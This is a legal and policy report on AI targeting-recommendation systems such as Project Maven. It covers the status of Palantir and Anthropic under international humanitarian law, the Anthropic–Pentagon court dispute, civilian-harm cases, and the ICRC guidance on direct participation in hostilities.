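# Legal status and accountability of AI companies whose systems recommend military targets

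## How targeting recommendation systems work and which legal questions they raise

A targeting recommendation system is software that analyses data and proposes or ranks targets for an armed force, while a person formally approves each attack. Private companies build, host and maintain much of this software. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare, but it has no special category for software companies or their engineers. Lawyers must therefore work out from general rules whether an enemy may attack those engineers, whether a court may punish them, and who is accountable when a recommended target turns out to be a school or a farm worker's car.

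The best documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir assembles. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

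### One target from sensor to strike

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that planners consider for possible action. It can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. Targeting means choosing and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. A Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision and force assignment, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, distinguishes planned targeting, against targets that staff already know about, from dynamic targeting, against targets that turn up during operations.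 Dynamic targeting usually leaves less time for checking.

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a lorry parked beside a warehouse. The footage joins satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and Palantir's software puts them on one map. The military therefore uses a company's product before anyone has identified a target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it.

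A computer-vision model then picks out the lorry, which appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. From 2022 a government body, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, handled production of Maven's vision models, so companies do not control every component. A human analyst reviews the label and confirms or rejects it.

The yellow box shows only that a vehicle of a certain shape is in a certain place. Whether the vehicle is a target depends on what it does for the enemy. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, sensors can detect physical characteristics, but functional ones are "often difficult to discern" and require reasoning from known facts. So analysts compare the detection with intelligence records on the warehouse, its users and the units nearby. The target then goes through vetting and validation before it joins a target list. If the records are years old and the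 warehouse now stores grain, even a correct detection can lead to a strike on the wrong target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, warned in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that when several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. It added that training data can quickly lose their value once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

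Large language models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots, entered this stage more recently. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. In Maven, they run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, the model in that platform during the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude.

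The next step is choosing a weapon. The commander prioritizes the targets, and Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike each one. In Pentagon demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. In one demonstration, quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the presenter moves a detection into this workflow with "left click, right click, left click". Maven also displays information about civilian populations, but this falls far short of a legal assessment. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) states that developers rarely build safeguards for judging civilian harm into such systems, and doubts that doing so is technically possible.

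A person then approves the attack and orders it through the same interface. Aircraft, missiles or artillery carry it out, and the user watches the effects through the same sensor feeds. This last step, damage assessment, informs any decision to strike again. Footage of a burning lorry confirms the hit, but not that the lorry carried rockets.

### Who supplies what

Companies supply staff as well as software. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) describes Palantir's long-standing use of "forward deployed engineers", civilian employees who work closely with clients to install and configure its systems in operational settings. How directly these engineers are involved in a given strike varies widely. One may install the software months before a war, while another may adjust it as targeting staff work through the day's list. The companies and people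 at issue fall into four supplier roles.

| Role | Contribution | Place in the process | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Combines data, models and interface into the system the military uses | Every step from data fusion to damage assessment | Palantir, for Maven |
| Model provider | Supplies a general AI model that runs inside a system someone else built | Pattern analysis, questions in plain language, courses of action | Anthropic, during the Iran war |
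| Cloud supplier | Rents out the storage and computing on which a military's systems run | Underneath the other steps | Amazon, as a seller of commercial cloud services |
| Field engineer | Sets up, adjusts or maintains the system alongside its military users | Before operations and sometimes during them | Palantir's forward deployed engineers |

Much of the legal analysis depends on whether the actor is a company, like the integrator, the model provider and the cloud supplier, or a person, like the field engineer.

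### Recommending a target and attacking one

Autonomous weapons raise a different problem from targeting recommendation systems. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in Sari (2026), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. A recommendation system does not meet this definition because a person still has to order the attack. Palantir relies on this distinction when it says that Maven "does not make lethal decisions".

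In practice, the gap between a system's recommendation and an attack can be narrow. A Palantir representative told the defence publication Janes about a case in which the company's platform sent targeting data straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes that the military decides how far to automate targeting, within legal bounds.

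Human approval also counts for less if the person does not really examine anything. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and the ICRC notes that stress and time pressure make it worse. It calls someone who launches an attack based only on the output a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC thinks these tools could help to locate civilians and reduce harm to them. It does not conclude that armed forces should give the tools up, but it holds that a human being must make the legal judgement. The campaign group Article 36 goes further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, calling on states to halt AI-driven target recommendations until new international rules exist.

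The group takes its name from a treaty article that obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful to use. The ICRC holds that this duty of legal review extends to decision software that affects how weapons are used. The duty rests on the state, not the supplier. A review can easily become outdated because software changes after approval. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey point out that its later use for targeting could fall outside an earlier review.

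### The rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Among the states that matter most here, the United States and Iran signed the treaty but did not ratify it, and Israel did not sign it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Its core rules still bind these states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and applies whether or not a state has joined the treaty.

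The principle of distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Combatants are members of a party's armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains. They have the right to fight, and the enemy may attack them at any time unless they surrender or are out of action through wounds, sickness or capture. The *Additional Protocol I of 1977* defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related groups, and it requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if the person's status is in doubt. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

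An object, such as a building or machine, is a military objective if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a school, house or place of worship serves a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it does not.

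Proportionality applies once there is a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. In the invented case, it would govern the risk to people living beside a warehouse full of rockets, but it could never make a warehouse full of grain a lawful target.

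The rules on precautions in attack bear most directly on recommendation software. Before an attack, those responsible must do everything feasible to verify the target, and they must cancel or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one. The ICRC's Interpretive Guidance (2009), an influential but non-binding document on civilians who take part in fighting, explains that they must judge in good faith, using all the information reasonably available in the situation. An attack on a person or object that the attacker wrongly believed to be a lawful target is therefore not automatically a violation, but it may be one if the staff skipped a check they could reasonably have made. The treaty definition of "feasible" takes in all the circumstances, including military ones, but does not settle whether commanders may plead lack of time when they chose the pace themselves.

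### Four questions that need separate answers

Public debate about these companies tends to conflate four questions: whether the enemy may attack a person, whether a court may prosecute that person for taking part, whether the enemy may attack company property, and who is liable for a wrong strike. In a variation of the lorry example, a field engineer sitting with the targeting staff adjusted the filter that brought the lorry to their attention.

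Whether the enemy may attack the engineer depends on the engineer's own conduct. The ICRC guidance treats contractors like any other civilians, and finds that the great majority of them do nothing that would remove their protection from attack. The exception is contractors whom a state has in effect absorbed into its armed forces by giving them a continuous combat role. Other contractors lose their protection if they directly participate in hostilities, for as long as they do so. The guidance's three-part test for direct participation considers the harm an act is likely to cause, how directly the act causes it, and whether the act is designed to help one side against the other.

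Direct participation in hostilities consists of specific acts by individuals, so a company cannot participate directly, and its employees do not become participants merely by working for it. Palantir's contracts and its chief executive's statements may well tie the company to a war, but Völkerrechtsblog argues that attributing that link to each employee would be legally problematic, since some of them maintain software for hospitals. Under the ICRC guidance, a private military company could in theory become a party to a civil war in its own right, but only if it had an organised armed force, which a software vendor ordinarily lacks.

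Combatants are immune from domestic prosecution for lawful acts of war, but civilians are not. IHL does not forbid civilians to take part in hostilities, but it gives them no right to do so. If Iran captured the engineer, it could therefore bring charges such as murder or arson under its national law, even if every strike had complied with IHL. The engineer would regain protection from attack after ceasing to take part, but would still face the charges. A soldier working alongside the engineer could be attacked at any time but would be immune from prosecution for the same lawful strike.

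Company property is judged by the two conditions for objects, regardless of the status of the staff. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. According to *Bombing Clouds* (2026), from the technology and conflict foundation ICT4Peace, there is a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it materially sustains AI-enabled targeting. Having a military customer is not enough on its own. Company equipment that supports an army's medical services or its handling of detainees would not meet the test, as Lawfare notes. Even if a data centre qualifies, the technicians inside remain civilians, and the attacker must take into account harm to them and to the hospitals or banks that depend on the same servers when judging proportionality.

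Other bodies of law govern liability for a strike on the wrong target. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state must make reparation for wrongful acts attributable to it. Commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever software they use, as Assaad and Dorsey stress, and they may face criminal charges. A company may face a civil claim for a defective product or for aiding and abetting someone else's wrong. Families affected by a strike on a school, such as the one at Minab in Iran, would have to seek redress under these rules.

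Losing protection from attack does not by itself make anyone liable in this sense. If the lorry did carry rockets and the strike was proportionate, the engineer may have taken a direct part in hostilities, but there would be no wrongful strike to be liable for. A programmer who introduced a fault into the software a year earlier, in an office far from the war, would normally keep full protection, but that fault could be central to a lawsuit. Civilians can also commit war crimes. According to the ICRC, whether an act is a war crime depends on its character and its connection to the conflict, regardless of the status of the person who committed it.

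## Project Maven: the companies behind the US targeting system

When Project Maven began in 2017, the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team wanted computer vision that could search drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The programme now produces ranked target lists for a whole air campaign. Google left the programme and Anthropic lost its place in it, both after disputes about how the military would use AI, and the Pentagon turned to another company each time.

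### From drone video to target lists

Google was the military's first technology partner on Maven. It withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and Palantir took its place, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept. US forces had already deployed the first models by then. Citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), Shabibi says the models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The Pentagon initially led the effort to train them, and several defence contractors helped, so an outsider can hardly trace a detection from that period to one firm.

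Palantir contributed the Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that it had replaced the eight or nine systems commanders had consulted for combat decisions. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

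Anthropic's model Claude joined the system in late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could then ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the combined system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The software, which had earlier spotted objects such as vehicles in video, now also suggested which objects were worth attacking and in what order.

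The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of the combined system. The White House reported that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. The White House called all of them legitimate, while journalists documented the destruction of civilian facilities. Brian Hudson states in the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

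In March 2026, with the inquiry into the strike on the Minab school still open, the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, a status meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the military. Foreign sales have followed. *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract on 27 November 2026 worth about $300 million for five years' access. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) describes the purpose as support for military decisions. Poland has ratified Additional Protocol I, so on the ICRC's reading of the duty of legal review, it must review the software itself.

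Palantir's forward deployed engineers work beside the targeting system's users, so their legal status became an issue when Iran threatened technology companies in 2026. Anthropic's staff, who worked further from operations, trained each new version of Claude, decided what it would refuse to do and negotiated the terms of use. According to Klare, the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

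### The van near Barisha

One early strike is documented from detection to claim for redress. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat Barakat was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the van, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the movement in his left hand.

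General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, told reporters that the vehicle had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards US forces. Relatives of the dead men told NPR (2020), the US public radio network, that the two cousins had run a van service and were not combatants. Barakat said the van had carried no weapons. The military rejected his claim. Its 14-page review concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, a Just Security article by an Airwars staff member.

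NPR later obtained the Pentagon's files, and they weaken that conclusion. Troops had fired warning shots only seconds before the airstrikes, so the men had almost no time to stop or turn. NPR also found that the Pentagon's only evidence that the men were fighters was the troops' split-second judgement in the dark. The pilot thought explosions had come from the van, which might have meant it carried weapons, but the military could not confirm what caused the explosions. Larry Lewis, an expert interviewed by NPR (2023), called the strike a misidentification. The files contain no record that anyone from the Pentagon contacted Barakat. A second review followed, but the Pentagon never released its results. Barakat told NPR (2024) that he could not find work because of his disability.

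Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If Lewis is right, the mistake came when people decided that its occupants were hostile. Palantir or any other supplier could fairly argue that the software had worked correctly. Yet the van might have passed unnoticed without it, so the detection was part of the causal chain even if it was not a defect. A more basic obstacle to suing a supplier was that Maven's part in the strike became public only with Manson's book in 2026, so for more than six years Barakat had no way of knowing that there was a company to sue.

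### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single case cannot show whether Maven changed the level of civilian harm. Shabibi therefore turned to Somalia, where the military introduced the software at Baledogle airbase in December 2017 and where Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. The Intercept published the same investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026); the last row is calculated from them.

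| Airwars data for Somalia | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths accompanied the rise in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. That higher toll is harder to reconcile with the claim that the software makes attacks more precise, although with numbers this small, a few very deadly strikes could account for it.

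US strike policy changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more deaths per strike even without Maven. The designation came before December 2017, so part of the "before" period already fell under the new policy.

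To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The Pentagon does not publish the information needed to do this, and The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The increase in strikes is consistent with the Pentagon's goals for Maven, which were more targets and a faster cycle. The policy and the software may have reinforced each other, with the policy permitting more strikes and the software finding more targets.

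Manson reports that the early models' detection accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If the military treated mistakes in Somalia as less important, the people living there bore the risk of testing an immature product.

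### The case that the software protects civilians

Palantir disputes the suggestion that Maven endangers civilians. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and better prepares the US military to win wars responsibly and precisely. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) presents civilian protection as a new focus of the company's message to a divided Washington.

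The Pentagon's public case is mostly about speed and the quality of decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran war that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". These tools could plausibly help protect civilians too. Officers who see satellite images, intercepts and the positions of their own forces in one place may notice a contradiction they would have missed across eight separate systems, and more precise information may let them choose a smaller weapon. US officials have also attributed the Minab strike to human error and described new technology as an unlikely cause.

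The Intercept found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, and Palantir's reply offered no casualty figures. The Somalia figures cannot disprove Palantir's claim that Maven protects civilians, for the same reason that they cannot show the company is at fault. The Pentagon holds strike records that could settle the question, but it is also the customer that wants to expand the system. As long as it keeps those records secret, outsiders have little reason to take Palantir's claim on trust.

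Faster analysis could give officers more time to check each target, but the pace of strikes in Iran suggests that commanders used much of the time saved to strike more targets. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if officers simply rely on the machine. Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. No such rule exists, and although a House defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, it would not stop their use after such harm.

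### What US rules leave to contractors

Palantir says that Maven makes no lethal decisions, and it has a legal reason to say so. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes advancing US interests by military action and significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons. It normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice or recommendations.

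The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House, issued more detailed guidance in 2011. It lists combat and the command of military forces among the functions that contractors may not perform. The Pentagon's instruction on dividing work between soldiers, civilian officials and contractors also reserves combat operations to the government. But it allows contractors to give technical advice on operating weapon systems and to provide other support that involves no discretion, even in direct support of combat.

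These rules leave a large role for a company like Palantir. Its engineers may build the filter that determines which detections an analyst sees first, repair a data feed during a bombing campaign and explain to an officer what a score means, but a government official must decide whether to attack. On paper, a recommendation system fits this division almost perfectly, because the contractor's product recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer.

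The 2011 guidance allows contractors to develop options for an official who can override them, but warns that their work must not come so close to the final product that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. Maven could have that effect when an officer receives a ranked list with locations and weapons already matched and has perhaps a minute for each entry. The guidance gives no minimum time or number of checks that would make the decision the officer's own.

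The US rules on contractors govern how agencies staff their work. The guidance gives victims no remedy, because outsiders cannot enforce it in court. The rules also do not decide anyone's status under IHL, so an engineer could stay within every US limit on contractors and still, depending on the task, take a direct part in hostilities.

### Anthropic's conditions and the Pentagon's answer

The staffing rules limit what a supplier may do for the military. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how far a supplier may restrict the military's use of its product. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

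Neither prohibition covered Maven's ordinary work, in which a person approves each attack. Anthropic therefore never demanded a veto over the kind of target recommendation the military used in Iran. Much of the public argument about the case has obscured how little control the company was asking for.

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wanted no such conditions. In January 2026 he directed the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and a day later Hegseth publicly ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported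 in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The bombing of Iran began the next day, while Maven was still using Claude.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a company having the power to refuse. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether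 Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

The episode also shows that a model provider may know little about what its model does in use. If the reports are accurate, Anthropic had to ask the integrator what its model had done.

On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department also barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic estimated that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also pointed out the contradiction in calling the model a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

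Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and each led to a separate case. Anthropic's own brief, Anthropic (2026), sets out the distinction.

| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April 2026: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
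| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: judge sets the designation aside | 25 September 2026: judges uphold it by 2 to 1 |
| What followed | Observers expect a long appeal | 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its criticism, and that it had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. The government's lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware.

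The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute and reached a different result. The majority read "supply chain risk" to include the risk that anyone, for any motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

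Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, and concluded that Congress did not intend it for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's side, arguing that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to wage war, and that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor plans no sabotage.

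That argument is persuasive where a model might refuse a task during an operation, but it is a weaker defence of what the Pentagon did. The Pentagon could have bought another product and let the contract lapse. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the department chose a rarely used security statute over ordinary procurement channels. This turned a disagreement over terms into a penalty that also affected Anthropic's work with other contractors.

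As of early December 2026, the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps the exclusion in place, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

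### Control over use and legal exposure

Keeping control over how its model is used can benefit a supplier, but each form of control also weakens its position in a lawsuit. A provider sued by a family over a strike on the wrong house would be in the strongest position if it had delivered a finished product to the government's specification and never learned what happened next.

A company that monitors how the military uses its model, or asks questions after a raid, gains knowledge, which is central to aiding and abetting claims. A company that can suspend its service could be asked why it did not. The government contractor defence, the US rule that shields a contractor sued for doing what the government specified or ordered, probably also suits a supplier under an "any lawful use" clause better than one that designs its own restrictions. Plaintiffs could use the D.C. Circuit's point about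 retraining to argue that a model provider's conduct continues after delivery, although the court was interpreting a procurement statute and its ruling does not settle civil liability.

Restrictions can also reduce a supplier's legal exposure. They may keep a model out of the uses most likely to cause unlawful harm, and they are evidence that the company did not intend such harm. If the military broke the terms, the supplier could blame the breach. Anthropic's two conditions would have offered little protection after a wrong strike in Iran, because they did not address target recommendations that a human approves. An "any lawful use" clause offers a similar benefit in principle, since it does not permit an unlawful strike. But a supplier that cannot see individual strikes cannot tell when the military has exceeded that permission.

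A company's legal exposure probably depends more on when it has control, and how real that control is, than on whether it has any. Limits built in before delivery should lower its exposure somewhat, or at least not raise it. If the company can still intervene after delivery, its exposure rises when it learns of serious abuses and does nothing. It can reduce the risk by acting, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit, but a US supplier that tries this with the Pentagon now has to consider Anthropic's exclusion.

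The September ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to accept the Pentagon's wording and ask few questions about particular strikes. But doing so would not fully protect them legally, because US courts can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

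## The Red Cross guidance on when a civilian takes part in hostilities

US staffing rules do not settle whether the enemy may lawfully attack a contractor who helps run a targeting system. Under IHL, that depends on Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, which removes civilians' protection from attack while they take a "direct part" in hostilities. Neither the protocol nor the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which use "active part" in English, define these phrases. The French texts use the same wording in both, so lawyers generally give the two English phrases the same meaning.

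The most influential attempt to fill this gap is *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, by Nils Melzer (2009), a legal adviser at the ICRC.

### Why the ICRC wrote it and what weight it has

Civilians have always supported wars by making weapons, growing food and paying taxes, but most of them did so far from the fighting. By the early 2000s much of the fighting had moved into towns, and some people farmed during the day and fought at night. Governments had also given much of their military work to contractors and civilian officials. Soldiers who could not tell who was fighting them were more likely to kill bystanders and to be attacked by people they mistook for bystanders.

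Between 2003 and 2008, the ICRC and the TMC Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, held five informal expert meetings. Each included 40 to 50 lawyers from armed forces, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations, who spoke for themselves and not for their employers.

By the fourth meeting, in November 2006, the experts had a full draft to discuss. Most praised it, according to Melzer's report, *Fourth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, but many had reservations about the details. Several found it too academic for commanders. Some objected that it left out human rights law and so might allow a state to kill an unarmed civilian in territory it controlled without first attempting an arrest. One expert rejected the basic framework and argued that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities should no longer count as civilians.

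The ICRC published the final text as its own view. Melzer does not claim that a majority of the experts agreed with every point, and he accepts that only a competent court or states acting together can give a binding interpretation. The guidance's authority therefore depends on how widely others use it. Courts and tribunals have cited it, military manuals refer to it and some UN bodies rely on it, according to *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025). The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a leading study of the law on cyber operations, generally accepts the guidance's three criteria.

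States are less united. Norway's military manual has a very similar test to the Guidance's, but Mačák's *Will the centre hold* (2023) lists manuals from seven other countries, including Britain, Canada and the United States, that either leave the term unexamined or use a different test. Several of these manuals are older than the Guidance.

### The three criteria

Under the Guidance, an act is direct participation only if it meets three criteria: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

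An act reaches the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity. Military harm has no minimum size and need not involve violence. Melzer's examples include clearing the enemy's mines, tapping its high command's communications and transmitting targeting information for an attack. An act that does not harm the enemy's forces can still reach the threshold if it is likely to kill or injure civilians or destroy civilian property, as sniping at villagers would. Cutting off a town's electricity would not be enough without some military effect, although other rules may forbid it. A saboteur whose charge fails to explode has still taken part, because the threshold depends on the likely result.

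Direct causation is the hardest criterion to apply to people who work with software. The act must cause the harm in "one causal step", which excludes work that only builds up or maintains a side's capacity to do harm. Alone, this test would exclude most of the people involved in a modern air attack, since few of them harm the enemy by their own acts alone. Melzer therefore adds that an act also qualifies if it forms an integral part of a specific, coordinated tactical operation and that operation directly causes the harm.

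The Red Cross guidance gives the example of a drone strike. Specialists fly the aircraft by remote control, someone illuminates the target, other aircrews collect data, radio operators transmit orders, and a commander oversees the whole operation. Only a few of these people could be said to cause the harm on their own, but all of them take a direct part in hostilities.

Under the guidance, whether a person takes a direct part in hostilities does not depend on whether the attack could have succeeded without them. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others would have been enough, but a farmer who feeds the army does not, although the army could not fight without food. Distance and delay are not decisive either. Laying a mine that explodes weeks later is direct participation, while cooking for troops at the front is not.

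Belligerent nexus means that the purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict by harming another. This criterion excludes bank robbers who exchange fire with the police, thieves who steal army equipment for their own use, and refugees who clog a road and delay an army. Civilians who block the same road to cover a retreat do meet it.

Purpose here means the purpose of the act, not the person's private motives, because soldiers cannot reliably judge motives during an operation. Civilians can therefore lose their protection even if they are children or an armed force compels them to take part. People who are wholly unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb, keep their protection. German federal prosecutors also took this objective view in a 2010 case about an air strike on fuel tankers, but Mačák notes that the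 Danish and Norwegian manuals take intent into account.

### Tactical intelligence and weapons production

Melzer counts identifying and marking targets as an integral part of an attack, along with analysing tactical intelligence and passing it to the attacking forces. Scientific research and the design and production of weapons are normally indirect participation. Targeting software has something in common with both groups, since companies design and produce it like a weapon, but militaries use it to analyse intelligence. The examples below come from the Guidance.

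| Activity | Direct participation | Normally indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Analysing tactical intelligence and passing it to attacking forces | Collecting intelligence that is not tactical |
| Homemade bombs | Planting and detonating the bomb | Buying or smuggling the parts, or assembling and storing the bomb in a workshop |
| Ammunition | Driving it to an active firing position at the front | Driving it from a factory to a port |
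| Aircraft bombs | Loading them for an attack on military objectives | Moving them to a storehouse for unspecified future use |
| Training | Training people for a predetermined hostile act | General recruitment and training |

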